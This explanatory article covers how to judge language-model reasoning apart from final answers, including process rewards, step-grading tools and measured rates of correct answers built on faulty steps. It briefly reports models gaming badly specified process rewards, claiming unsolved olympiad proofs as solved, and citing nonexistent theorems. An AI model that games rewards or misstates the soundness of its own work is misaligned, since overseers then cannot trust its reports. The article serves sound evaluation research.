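# Separating answer correctness from solution path in evaluating reasoning in language models

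## What does it mean to judge reasoning apart from the answer?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the text before it. Developers now use these models for multi-step problems in mathematics, science and programming, and researchers try to measure how well the models reason. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) defines reasoning as arriving at a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. Most evaluators score only the conclusion, although this definition also covers the steps.

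Evaluators usually test reasoning with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with an answer key. They give the model each problem and compare the last answer the model states with the key. Final-answer accuracy is the share of problems on which the two match. A short program can do the comparison, so nobody has to read the working. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, every answer is a whole number, so the program only has to check that two strings of digits are identical.

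However, evaluators can usually read a model's working. Models do better on multi-step problems when they write out intermediate steps first, and the text a model writes before its answer is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A trace may include digressions and abandoned approaches. The solution path is only the sequence of steps that the model presents as leading from the problem to the answer. A path is sound if its steps are true or validly derived and together establish the answer. Judging reasoning apart from the answer means assessing whether the path is sound separately from whether the answer matches the key.

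### Four cases from one problem

A solution can be judged on whether its final answer matches the reference and whether an expert considers its derivation valid, which gives four possible combinations. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) represents each judgment with a variable that equals 1 when the answer is yes. A single school algebra problem can produce all four combinations. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. What is the numerator? The reference answer is 14, since 14/35 reduces to 2/5 and 35 is 3 × 14 − 7.

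| Case | Working | Stated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound path | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 2(3x − 7) = 6x − 14, so x = 14 | 14 |
| Right answer, unsound path | "To undo the simplification, multiply the top by the number the problem subtracts": 2 × 7 = 14 | 14 |
| Wrong answer, sound path | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 2(3x − 7) = 6x − 14, so x = 14, with the digits swapped in copying | 41 |
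| Wrong answer, unsound path | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 2(3x − 7) = 6x − 7, so x = 7 | 7 |

The multiply-by-7 rule is not a valid rule of algebra. It works here only because 7 happens to be both the common factor of 14 and 35 and the number in the problem. If we change 2/5 to 4/5, the rule gives 28, but the true numerator is 4. Shukla and colleagues call a right answer with invalid reasoning a silent reasoning failure. Their example is a solution in which two arithmetic errors cancel out.

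The steps in the solution that ends in 41 establish 14, so they are a sound route to the correct answer, and the error is in copying it to the answer line. Good work can also end in a wrong answer for more complicated reasons.

Two of these four solutions reach the correct answer and two follow a sound path, but only one does both. Final-answer accuracy and the share of sound paths are therefore both 50%, so an evaluator who compared only the averages would see no discrepancy. To find it, the evaluator would have to look at the solutions one at a time.

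### A score as evidence of an ability

People mostly use a benchmark score to predict whether a model will handle other problems of the same kind. That inference holds only if the score came from the ability the benchmark is meant to test. The multiply-by-7 solver will get the next problem wrong, even though it answered the fraction problem correctly.

Cognitive scientists describe this as the difference between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, what a system does on a particular occasion under particular constraints. A student can perform well without competence by copying from a neighbor, or have the competence but perform badly because of nerves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction, which comes from Noam Chomsky's linguistics of the 1960s, to language models, where memorized test items can produce good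 performance without competence, and an awkward prompt format or a limit on output can hide competence the model has.

Educational testing has worked on the same difficulty for decades. Its main reference is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American associations of education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists (AERA, APA and NCME). The 1999 edition was the first to treat "response processes" explicitly as a source of evidence that a test is valid, according to Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*. Such evidence concerns the fit between the ability a test is supposed to measure and what examinees do when they respond. Under Standard 1.8 of that edition, anyone whose interpretation of scores rests on a premise about the mental operations examinees use should have theoretical or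 empirical support for that premise. The edition also lists items that test takers can solve "in ways that were not intended" as a cause of bias.

*Evidence based on Response Processes*, a slide from NAGB, the board that oversees the US national school assessment, gives the typical case. If a test claims to measure higher-order thinking, its developers have to show that test takers are not simply recalling something from memory. They can have people think aloud or show their work, or they can record eye movements or response times. The developers of an adult-education test in Massachusetts used response times to check whether examinees were guessing without reading the questions, and largely ruled this out. Ercikan, Guo and Por, writing for the OECD, describe digital assessments that collect such process data at scale, including some designed to measure the response process itself.

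Practice has lagged well behind the principle. Padilla and Benítez cite a 2007 review in which only 1.8% of validity papers covered examinees' response processes. Evaluators of language models who rely on answer keys therefore aren't breaking with an established practice in human testing, but they have less excuse, since a model will write out its working on every item for very little money.

### Separate marks for method and accuracy

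AQA, an exam board in England, credits method separately from accuracy when marking mathematics exams. In its *GCSE Mathematics 8300/1H Higher Tier Paper 1 Non-Calculator Mark scheme* (2024), for an exam that pupils take at about 16, an M mark rewards a correct method that could lead to a correct answer, an A mark rewards accuracy that follows from a correct method, and a B mark does not depend on method. A pupil who writes 1.5 × 1.5 = 3 where the question calls for 1.5 squared gets the M mark but not the A mark.

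A worked example in AQA's *Notes and guidance* (2024) shows how the marks separate on a linear equation. The solution runs through 2(8d − 3) = 5(3d − 7) to d = −29, with one method mark for forming either side, another for the expanded equation 16d − 6 = 15d − 35, and an accuracy mark for −29. One student expands correctly, slips in the final subtraction and writes −41, which earns two marks out of three. Another writes 16d − 5 in place of 16d − 6 and earns one, even though the final answer of −30 follows correctly from the faulty line. (Some questions do give credit for work that follows correctly from an earlier mistake; this one does not.)

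On the same pattern, the complete solution to the fraction problem would score 3, the copying error 2, the faulty expansion 1 and the multiply-by-7 rule 0. If they were marked only against an answer key, the complete solution and the multiply-by-7 rule would each score 1, and the other two would score 0. Scoring a benchmark by final-answer accuracy is like awarding only what AQA calls B marks.

Under the boards' rules, a student who writes −29 with no working gets all three marks, unless the question requires working, in which case the bare answer gets none. Examiners must give the benefit of the doubt when they are unsure whether an answer came from an incorrect method, and must penalize the answer when they are sure it did. So a student who uses the multiply-by-7 rule scores nothing if they write it down but full marks if they don't, because marking the method can only catch errors that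 appear on the page.

Students can also earn method marks without using the method the examiner had in mind. AQA directs examiners to credit any valid method. OCR, another English board, tells them to give "equivalent marks for equivalent work" as far as possible when a method is missing from the mark scheme, and since November 2024 its guidance has listed bar models and ratio tables as examples. Deciding what counts as valid is harder when a language model uses a method that nobody anticipated.

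### The answer, the written path and the computation

An examiner who sees correct algebra in a pupil's work can normally assume that the pupil used it to get the answer. With a language model, that assumption needs separate evidence, because the answer, the written path and the computation are distinct. The answer is the final result the model states. The written path is the text presented as leading to that result. The computation is the set of numerical operations inside the model that produced both.

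Suppose the fraction problem and its solution were in a model's training data. The model might produce 14 from memory and still write flawless algebra above it, even if the algebra played no part in determining the answer. A model might also use a reliable internal procedure but give a garbled explanation. Written steps can still help produce the answer, because each piece of text a model generates depends on the text already there. A trace's faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what produced the answer, and it has to be tested empirically for a given model and task.

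van Duijn and colleagues sort the evidence for claims about machine cognition into three levels. Behavioral evidence comes from what the model does, with its insides treated as a black box. Representational evidence concerns what information its internal activity encodes, and mechanistic evidence concerns whether the model uses that information in producing its output. A written path, however detailed, belongs to the behavioral level along with the answer. It is much richer than the answer, but it is still output. Shukla and colleagues accept the same limit for their own score, which they restrict to the transcript and do not extend to a model's private computation.

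How much this limit matters depends on what the evaluator wants. An evaluator who needs a correct proof can check the written one and ignore where it came from. But predicting how the model will do on the next problem requires looking at the computation behind the proof, because the model will use that computation again.

### Outcome-based and process-based feedback

Work on training made the contrast between answer and path a standard topic in this field. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared two ways of teaching a model to solve GSM8K problems. Outcome-based feedback covers only the final result, while process-based feedback covers each step. In their experiments, process-based feedback came either from human-written solutions that the model learned to imitate or from people who checked the model's own steps.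 These annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that one would have to undo to reach the solution.

The team at DeepMind reported two error rates. The final-answer error rate is the share of problems with a wrong answer. The trace error rate is the share of problems *with a correct answer* on which the trace contains at least one wrong step. The team separated the two because a teacher can easily filter out solutions that end in a wrong answer, but solutions with bad steps and a right answer pass the filter and reach the student. Without any learned grader, models trained on final answers got 23.5% of problems wrong and models trained to imitate human solutions got 22.3% wrong, so judged by answers alone, the choice of training method seemed to hardly matter. But low trace error required process-based feedback or a learned grader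 that imitated it.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI returned to the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using a stronger model, harder problems and far more human labels. The fraction problem above comes from a screenshot of their labeling tool. Workers rated each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 ratings on 75,000 solutions. The researchers used these ratings to train a process-supervised reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. They multiplied the probabilities to score the whole solution, so one doubtful step lowers the score however good the others are. They trained an outcome-supervised reward model on whether the final answer was right, but noted that this automatic grading mislabels solutions that reach the correct answer through incorrect reasoning.

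When each reward model picked the best of many sampled solutions, the process-supervised one did better, choosing solutions whose final answers matched the key on 78.2% of a 500-problem test set. The experiment is good evidence that checking steps helps to find right answers. It did not measure how many of the selected solutions had sound paths, which Uesato and colleagues' trace error rate was designed to assess.

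The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward as 1 if the final answer passes a check and 0 otherwise, and a process reward as a sum r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r_t scores step t given the problem and the steps so far. Unlike in Lightman and colleagues' product, several good steps in a sum can outweigh a false one, even though one false step makes a derivation unsound. The textbook notes that outcome rewards are easier to collect but don't show which step went wrong, while process rewards are more informative but harder to collect and easier for a model to exploit if badly specified.

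Because human step labels are expensive, developers have turned to automatic ones. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, which estimates a step's quality by sampling, and notes that the estimate still depends on the final answer. In outline, a model continues from the step many times, and the method counts how often it reaches the answer in the key. That count measures how likely the step is to lead to the expected answer, not whether the step is true, so the multiply-by-7 rule would get a very high label.

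## What makes a solution path good?

Besides checking whether a step is true, evaluators ask whether it follows from earlier steps, whether the solution needs it and whether anything is missing. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) surveyed these criteria in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* and found that researchers use the same terms with different meanings. They proposed four groups: groundedness (agreement with the facts in the question and any supplied documents), validity, coherence and utility. Other evaluators add completeness and efficiency, which apply mainly to the path as a whole.

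### Six criteria

The examples in the table use a short problem. A rectangular garden has a perimeter of 20 m and is 2 m longer than it is wide. What is its area? The length and width add up to 10 m, so the width is 4 m, the length is 6 m and the area is 24 m². Each example fails one criterion and passes the others.

| Criterion | Definition | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual truth | The step agrees with the problem and with known facts | "The perimeter is 24 m." |
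| Logical validity | The step follows from what is already known | "The perimeter is an even number, so the length is 6 m." |
| Coherence | Earlier text supplies whatever the step relies on | "Half of the 8 is 4, so the width is 4 m," when nothing explains the 8 |
| Usefulness | The step helps to reach the answer | "A square with this perimeter would have an area of 25 m²." |
| Completeness | The path contains everything needed to establish the answer | "A width of 4 m and a length of 6 m fit, so the area is 24 m²," with nothing to rule out other dimensions |
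| Efficiency | The path costs no more than it needs to | Trying widths of 0.1 m, 0.2 m, 0.3 m and so on until 4 m fits |

Some of these criteria are hard to tell apart. Lee and Hockenmaier use the false statement that Albert Einstein died in 1965 to distinguish truth from validity. If the question gives the year as 1955, the step contradicts the question. If earlier steps say only that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, the step is a bad inference from them. Validity and completeness differ in how much a reader may fill in. A strict logician would call the completeness example invalid, while a teacher would accept it because the question implies only one answer.

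Coherence depends more on the reader than the other criteria do. In one set of science explanations, annotators on one project marked the step "A part of something is present in that something" necessary, while those on another marked it unnecessary.

Lee and Hockenmaier found two meanings of utility. A step is useful in the first sense if it belongs to a correct solution. Its utility in the second sense is the probability of reaching the right answer from that point, as in Math-Shepherd's labels.

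Scores with the same name can therefore measure different things. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025) defines a coherent step as one that follows logically from the steps before it, which is close to validity in the table. *EvalQReason* (Freja, Catak and colleagues, 2026) measures coherence by how much the model's probabilities for the next piece of text shift between adjacent steps. "Faithfulness" can mean agreement with the problem and the earlier steps, or it can mean that the trace reflects what produced the answer. None of the six criteria covers the second meaning.

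### The first false step

Many evaluators simplify the task by looking only for a solution's first error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) applies this approach to 237 solutions to physics questions. It defines the first false step as the earliest step that commits to a false claim about the problem, the relevant physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning.

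Under their rule, a model may propose an approach, test it, find it inadequate and drop it without having made an error. For example, a model can correctly apply conservation of energy and then abandon the idea, but applying it incorrectly counts as an error even if the model later drops the approach. In discussions during a pilot study, annotators disagreed more about how to treat exploration than about anything else.

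The rule also covers false claims that don't affect the final answer. Irrelevant false statements and mistakes that the model later corrects count as errors, but irrelevant true statements do not. Suppose a body falls from height R in the problem, but the model writes 2R in step 2, and a separate mistake in step 7 causes the wrong final answer. The first false step is step 2. Annotators don't have to decide which mistake caused the wrong answer, a judgment that Yeadon and colleagues considered less reliable.

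Evaluators disagree about whether omissions count as errors. Yeadon and colleagues do not count a plausible claim as false merely because the solution does not justify it. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count a missing condition or justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity. They apply this rule in *ProcessBench*, a collection of 3,400 mathematics solutions in which experts marked the earliest error. A solution with a large gap but no false statement could therefore pass under the first rule and fail under the second.

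Zheng and colleagues stop labeling at the earliest error because later steps are hard to classify. If a model finds x = 2 when x is 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but still use the wrong number. However, recent models often go back and correct themselves, and labels that stop at the first error miss these corrections. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) proposes labeling later steps too, counting a step as incorrect if it builds on the mistake and as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach.

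### One flawed solution, judged by every criterion

Here is a solution to the garden problem that reaches the right answer.

| Step | True? | Follows? | Inputs explained? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The perimeter is 20 m, so the length and width add up to 10 m. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Of all rectangles with this perimeter, the square has the smallest area. | **No** | **No** | Yes | **No** |
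| 3. The remaining 8 m is twice the width, so the width is 4 m. | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| 4. The length is 4 + 2 = 6 m. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. The area is 6 × 4 = 24 m². | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Step 2 is false, because the square has the largest area. It is also useless, since no later step uses it. Step 3 is true and a reader can derive it, but the solution omits that the 8 comes from subtracting the 2 m difference from 10 m, so the path is slightly incomplete. The path is reasonably efficient, with one wasted step out of five.

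The criteria lead to different verdicts on the whole solution. It is correct by final-answer accuracy. It goes wrong at step 2 by Yeadon and colleagues' rule, and it isn't a sound path in the strict sense, because one of its steps is false. Deleting the false sentence would leave no false claims, but the 8 would still be unexplained. Whether that counted as an error would depend on the evaluator's rule about omissions.

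### From ROSCOE to ReasonEval

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to automate such judgments. Earlier automatic scores for generated text compared two whole texts and could not assess individual reasoning steps. *ROSCOE* lists nine kinds of error, including arithmetic mistakes, missing steps, redundancy and contradictions between steps. It also defines 18 scores in four families: semantic alignment, semantic similarity, logical inference and language coherence.

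The alignment scores are computed by turning each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. A step's alignment with the problem is (1 + c)/2, where c is its similarity to the closest sentence in the problem, on a scale from −1 to 1. One of the scores is the average of this value over the steps. For the logical scores, a separate classifier estimates the probability that two statements contradict each other, and the highest probability determines the score.

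Similarity of meaning is a weak test of mathematical correctness, since "6 × 4 = 24" and "6 × 4 = 25" are almost the same sentence. Some of the scores also compare the solution with a reference solution, and Freja and colleagues note that this tends to penalize solutions that reach the answer by a different route.

Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, replaced text similarity with a trained judge called ReasonEval. It reads the problem and the solution and gives each step three probabilities that add up to 1: positive (correct and helpful), neutral (correct but making no progress) and negative (incorrect). The researchers trained it on Lightman and colleagues' human step ratings. Two scores for step i follow from the probabilities:

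validityᵢ = p(positive) + p(neutral)

redundancyᵢ = p(neutral)

The validity of a whole solution is the lowest validity of any step, and its redundancy is the highest redundancy of any step. Suppose the judge gave step 2 of the garden solution probabilities of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90, for a validity of 0.10. If step 3 had a validity of 0.85 and the other steps 0.98, the solution's validity would be 0.10, whereas the average would be 0.78. In the researchers' tests, the minimum detected errors better than the average did. The minimum also avoids a problem with the product that Lightman and colleagues used, which falls as solutions get longer. For example, twenty steps at 0.98 each multiply to 0.67.

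The garden solution would have low redundancy even though step 2 is useless, because ReasonEval counts a step as redundant only if it is correct. If step 2 had "largest" instead of "smallest", most of its probability would move from negative to neutral, and the solution's validity and redundancy would both rise.

To test ReasonEval, Xia and colleagues collected 159 solutions that all reached the right answer, 83 of which contained a wrong step. They measured how often a judge ranks a randomly chosen flawed solution below a randomly chosen clean one, where guessing gives 50%. The best version of ReasonEval scored 90.8%, while the two ROSCOE families they tried scored 57.5% and 49.6%. A judge trained on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels scored 77.3%, while ReasonEval built on the same base model scored 85.1% with about a sixth as many labeled solutions. This suggests that whether a step tends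 to lead to the answer is a noisy substitute for whether the step is correct.

Redundancy was much harder to detect. On a separate set of 300 solutions, every version of ReasonEval scored between 62% and 66%. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) suggests this is partly because annotators find it harder to define necessity consistently than correctness. Necessity also depends on the rest of the solution. If a solution derives the width of the garden in two ways, you can remove either derivation but not both. *PRMBench* (2025) nevertheless uses a grading prompt that instructs the judge to evaluate each step independently while scoring its redundancy.

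Xia and colleagues then used ReasonEval to estimate the share of correct answers that came with a faulty step, which Uesato and colleagues called trace error. They tested ten models specialized in mathematics from 2023 and early 2024. One version of WizardMath with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 31.0% of problems right, and an older version with 70 billion got 18.7%, but their trace errors were almost identical, at 16.7% and 16.5%. Across the ten models, trace error fell as accuracy rose and then leveled off at about 20%.

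Two features of the study weaken that result. The more accurate model probably solved some harder problems, where mistakes are more likely, so it may still have improved on the problems that both models solved. The estimates also depend on a cutoff for calling a solution faulty. Human checks of two models came within about three percentage points of the estimates, but this is not independent confirmation because the researchers had used those checks to help choose the cutoff.

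ReasonEval scored solutions from the Abel family as more redundant because they often began by restating the problem. Solutions with wrong answers were also more redundant than those with right ones. The scores were also useful for choosing training data. After the researchers removed low-validity and high-redundancy examples, a model trained on the remaining 57% reached 22.0% accuracy, compared with 22.2% for the full set and 20.0% for a random selection of the same size.

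### True steps that prove nothing

Grading each step cannot replace judging the argument as a whole. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), a study of how models handle olympiad mathematics, illustrates this with an invalid proof that 3²ⁿ − 1 is divisible by 8 for every positive whole number n. The proof only checks n = 1, 2 and 3, which give 8, 80 and 728. All three results are divisible by 8, but they don't prove the statement for every n.

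Every calculation is correct, and so is the general statement, because 3²ⁿ equals 9ⁿ and 9ⁿ − 1 is always a multiple of 9 − 1. But checking three cases does not prove a claim about infinitely many. The same method would "prove" that n² + n + 41 is always prime. It is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 41 × 41.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends using mechanical checks, such as verifying the arithmetic or running a formal proof checker, rather than judgments of plausibility where possible. An arithmetic check would pass all three calculations here, but a proof checker would reject the argument because it also tests whether the conclusion follows. An evaluator working step by step can also catch the fault, but only by treating the conclusion as a step and checking whether it follows from the earlier ones.

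Olympiad graders judge the argument as a whole. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the scale Google DeepMind used for 60 proof problems. A fully correct, rigorous and complete proof gets 7 points, an almost correct one with minor errors gets 6, a mostly incorrect one with some relevant results gets 1, and a completely incorrect or irrelevant one gets 0. Human experts may also give the scores in between.

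The drop from 6 to 1 reflects how much of a proof can depend on a single step. A proof with nine good steps and one bad one might earn 6 if the bad step is a slip, or 1 if everything else depends on it. The garden solution would probably get 6, although taking the minimum step score, as ReasonEval does, would put it near the bottom of the scale. The three divisibility checks would probably get 0 or 1, even though each calculation would score well on its own.

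A detailed marking scheme falls between the two approaches. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng et al., 2026) uses one for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with one of the seven points given for a formula for each digit of a number. To test graders, the researchers planted errors in correct proofs. They deducted more points for errors in fundamental parts, because a gap there usually loses points elsewhere too. Such a scheme shows where a proof gained or lost points, but someone has to write it for each problem, and it may not fit a proof that takes another route.

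### Rankings that accuracy hides

If these criteria capture something that final answers miss, they should sometimes rank models differently. Two proposals from 2026 tested this, with different results.

In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a judge model (a language model that grades another's work) rate each trace from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. They use "faithfulness" to mean internal consistency without hidden shortcuts. They convert each rating s to (s − 1)/4 and average the four results to get the trace's score, so ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 3 give 0.75.

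The researchers then counted only the traces in which the model was most confident, because deployed systems often use confidence to choose among several attempts. They sampled 16 traces per problem and estimated the model's confidence in each from the probabilities of the least likely 10% of its words and word fragments. The filtered reasoning score is the average quality of traces sampled from the most confident tenth.

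Researchers tested nine openly available models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on six benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest accuracy, 73.5%, but ranked seventh on the filtered score. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got only 42.9% of problems right, which placed it eighth on accuracy, but it ranked second on the filtered score. Two models that tied at 63.6% accuracy on a set of competition problems differed by 16.5 points out of 100 on the filtered score.

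The choice of traces accounts for part of these reversals. Over the most confident half of each model's traces, Phi-4-Reasoning scored 81.5 and the small DeepSeek model 72.2. Over the most confident tenth, Phi-4-Reasoning fell to 69.7 and the DeepSeek model rose to 79.9. Many of Phi-4-Reasoning's confident traces held a short correct solution followed by repetitive text. The repetition lowered their quality ratings and inflated the confidence estimate. So the filtered score is useful for deciding whether to trust a model's most confident outputs, but it isn't a general ranking of reasoning ability.

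Three of the four ratings, faithfulness, coherence and utility, correlated with one another at 0.90 or above (1 is a perfect correlation), so the judge was in effect rating only factuality and one overall quality. The judge also saw the correct answer, which may have affected how it rated the reasoning.

Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, combined six scores in a framework called RQEval and applied it to seven models on 975 problems:

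- Correctness is final-answer accuracy.
- Consistency is how often three attempts at a problem give the same answer.
- Robustness is how often a right answer survives rewording of the question.
- Local logical coherence is 1 minus the average share of neighboring sentences that a classifier labels as contradictory.
- Efficiency combines correctness with the length of the output, and a wrong answer scores 0.
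- Stability is how similar the traces are across the three attempts.

The researchers combined the scores using seven sets of weights, for uses such as medical triage and legal work. Six of the seven produced the same ranking as accuracy alone. Only the weights for small devices, which put half the total on efficiency, changed the order, swapping two pairs of models by margins of 0.005 and 0.001.

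Şenol and colleagues found large changes in ranking in an earlier version of their analysis, but withdrew that finding after correcting two mistakes. Their program accepted the answer "D" whenever a d appeared in a word such as "drastic", and it counted two attempts as inconsistent if they gave the same answer in different words. The corrected scores for correctness, consistency, robustness and efficiency mostly rise and fall together, as expected, since all four depend on the final answer.

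Local coherence was the exception. Its correlation with correctness was −0.08, with an uncertainty range of −0.44 to 0.29, based on only 28 combinations of model and benchmark. Phi-2, the least accurate model, had the highest coherence score. That doesn't show that it reasoned well, because the score detects only contradictions between neighboring sentences. The divisibility "proof" would probably get a perfect score, and a one-sentence answer automatically gets one.

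### Criteria that depend on the purpose

A proof has to be complete, because its purpose is to remove doubt. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), which graded models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, found that they often treated critical steps as trivial without justifying them. OpenAI's o3-mini frequently did so even when the whole proof depended on the step. A grader has to deduct points for an unjustified step, even if the step is correct.

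A quick estimate can leave out much more. To estimate the number of seconds in a year, someone might round to 4,000 seconds in an hour, 25 hours in a day and 300 days in a year, then multiply to get 30 million. The exact figure for a 365-day year is 31,536,000, so the estimate is about 5% too low. A proof would need a bound on the rounding error. Someone who only wants to know whether the figure is closer to 3 million or 30 million does not need the bound, and working it out would take longer than the estimate.

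Usefulness and efficiency vary in the same way. Restating the problem, which made Abel's solutions look redundant, makes a model more expensive to run but may help a student follow the solution. In RQEval, efficiency has a weight of 50% for small devices and 3% for legal work, where local coherence has a weight of 35%. Şenol and colleagues present these weights as illustrative defaults for practitioners to adjust.

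The importance of truth and validity varies less from task to task, since a false step or a bad inference can mislead someone using an estimate as well as someone reading a proof. But even a true, valid and complete solution can be poor evidence of a particular skill if the model used a method that did not require that skill.

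## How often does a correct answer rest on faulty reasoning?

Published estimates of the share of correct answers that rest on faulty reasoning range from under 1% to 100%. They are based on different models, problems and definitions of a fault. Guessing accounts for some correct answers with faulty reasoning, and its effect can be calculated without an experiment.

### Guessing and the answer format

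Suppose a model solves 40% of the questions on a four-option test by sound reasoning and guesses at random on the other 60%. A quarter of the guesses are right, which adds 15 percentage points, so its final-answer accuracy is 55%. Guesses therefore make up 27% of its correct answers (15 of every 55).

In general, if s is the share of questions the model solves soundly and g is the chance that a guess is right:

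accuracy = s + (1 − s)g

unsound share of correct answers = (1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

The same model would look quite different on tests with other answer formats.

| Answer format | Chance that a guess is right | Accuracy | Correct answers that are guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 50% | 70% | 43% |
| Four options | 25% | 55% | 27% |
| Ten options | 10% | 46% | 13% |
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 40.06% | 0.15% |

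The share of correct answers that rest on faulty reasoning also falls as the model improves. On the four-option test, guesses make up 69% of correct answers for a model that solves 10% of the questions soundly, but 2.7% for a model that solves 90% soundly.

Guesses are rarely completely random. A model that can rule out two of the four options guesses right half the time. An open-ended format also gives less protection than the table suggests, because people who write competition problems tend to choose ones with neat answers. *Brains vs. Bytes* gives the example of finding every function f for which f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y). Trying f(x) = kx makes both sides equal to kx² − ky², so every function of this form works, and these are the only ones that do. A solution also has to prove that no other function works, but a solver who skips that proof still matches the answer key.

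### From word problems to competition problems

To measure directly how often a correct answer rests on faulty reasoning, people have to read the solutions. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had raters check the reasoning behind 200 correct answers to grade-school word problems from each of ten versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. The share with at least one wrong step ranged from 3.4% to 19.8% across the versions. The best earlier result they cite was 14.0%, from a much larger model.

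The two training methods with almost the same accuracy differed much more in how often a correct answer contained a wrong step. The rate was 19.8% after training on final answers and 11.4% after training on human solutions. As a share of all problems, these cases made up about 15% and 9%, respectively.

These rates are averages over two raters, who often disagreed. For the model at 19.8%, the rate would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters marked it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

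Zheng and colleagues extended the measurement to harder problems in ProcessBench, using solutions from twelve openly available models of 2024 and earlier. Among solutions with correct final answers, experts found an error in:

- 3.5% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems)
- 18.8% on MATH (competition problems)
- 32.2% on OlympiadBench
- 51.8% on Omni-MATH, another olympiad-level set

The rate rose with difficulty for every model, and no model stood out as much worse than the rest.

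Longer solutions explain little of the increase in flawed solutions among those with correct answers. Solutions had about five steps on GSM8K and about eight on Omni-MATH. If each step had been as reliable on Omni-MATH as on GSM8K, only 5% or 6% of the Omni-MATH solutions with correct answers would have contained an error.

The true rates may be higher than the published ones. Zheng and colleagues had three experts read each solution and added up to two more if necessary until three agreed. They discarded the solutions on which no three experts agreed, about 30% of the total. On Omni-MATH, the first three experts agreed on 80% of the solutions they judged error-free but on only 48% of those with an error, so flawed solutions were probably more common among those discarded than among those kept.

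### Olympiad problems in 2025

For *Brains vs. Bytes*, seven evaluators with olympiad or doctoral backgrounds graded five models on 455 problems from the 2009–2023 shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Some problems had a definite final answer, which allowed a direct comparison between the correctness of the answer and that of the reasoning.

| Model | Correct final answers | Fully correct solutions among these |
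|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.2% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 48.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43.8% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 35.0% | 0% |
| o1 | 30.8% | 12.5% |

The samples behind these percentages seem to be small. The figures for o3-mini match 14 correct answers to 29 problems, with two fully correct solutions. The individual rates are therefore imprecise, but it is hard to attribute the result for all five models to chance. The shortlists had also been public for years, so a model could have remembered an answer without the proof. In four of the five models, the most common fault was citing a theorem or fact that does not exist.

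*Proof or Bluff?* tested eleven models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Grading began within hours of the problems' release, which reduced the risk that models were repeating remembered solutions. Each model tried each problem four times, and two experts scored each proof out of 7, for a maximum total of 42. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 12.6 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. None of the other seven averaged more than 2.0.

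Most of these problems ask for a proof and have no final answer, so the scores can't be used to calculate what share of correct answers rest on unsound reasoning. But leading models at the time rivaled top human contestants in competitions that check only numerical answers, and those results poorly predicted whether the models could write a proof. The models presented the problem as solved in all but two attempts, in which o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution.

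*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) checks both answers and reasoning on the same problems. Its benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 new test problems written by olympiad medalists. Each requires the model either to find the best constant in an inequality (a bound problem) or to choose which of several signs, such as ≥ or <, belongs between two expressions (a relation problem).

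A simple bound problem asks for the largest C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b. The ratio (a + b)/√(ab) is 2 when a = b = 1 and 2.5 when a = 1 and b = 4. A model might conclude from these two examples that C is 2, which is correct, but the examples don't prove it. One judge model checks for this kind of generalization. Three others check for logical gaps, improper rounding and miscalculation, and a solution counts as sound only if it passes all four checks.

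| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound steps | Correct answers that fail a step check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 76% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% |

Of these four models, o3 ranks last when only the answers are graded but first when the steps are also checked. The limit of 10,000 tokens (words or word fragments) per response probably contributed to o3's low answer accuracy. With a higher limit, its share of correct answers with sound steps rose to about 31%.

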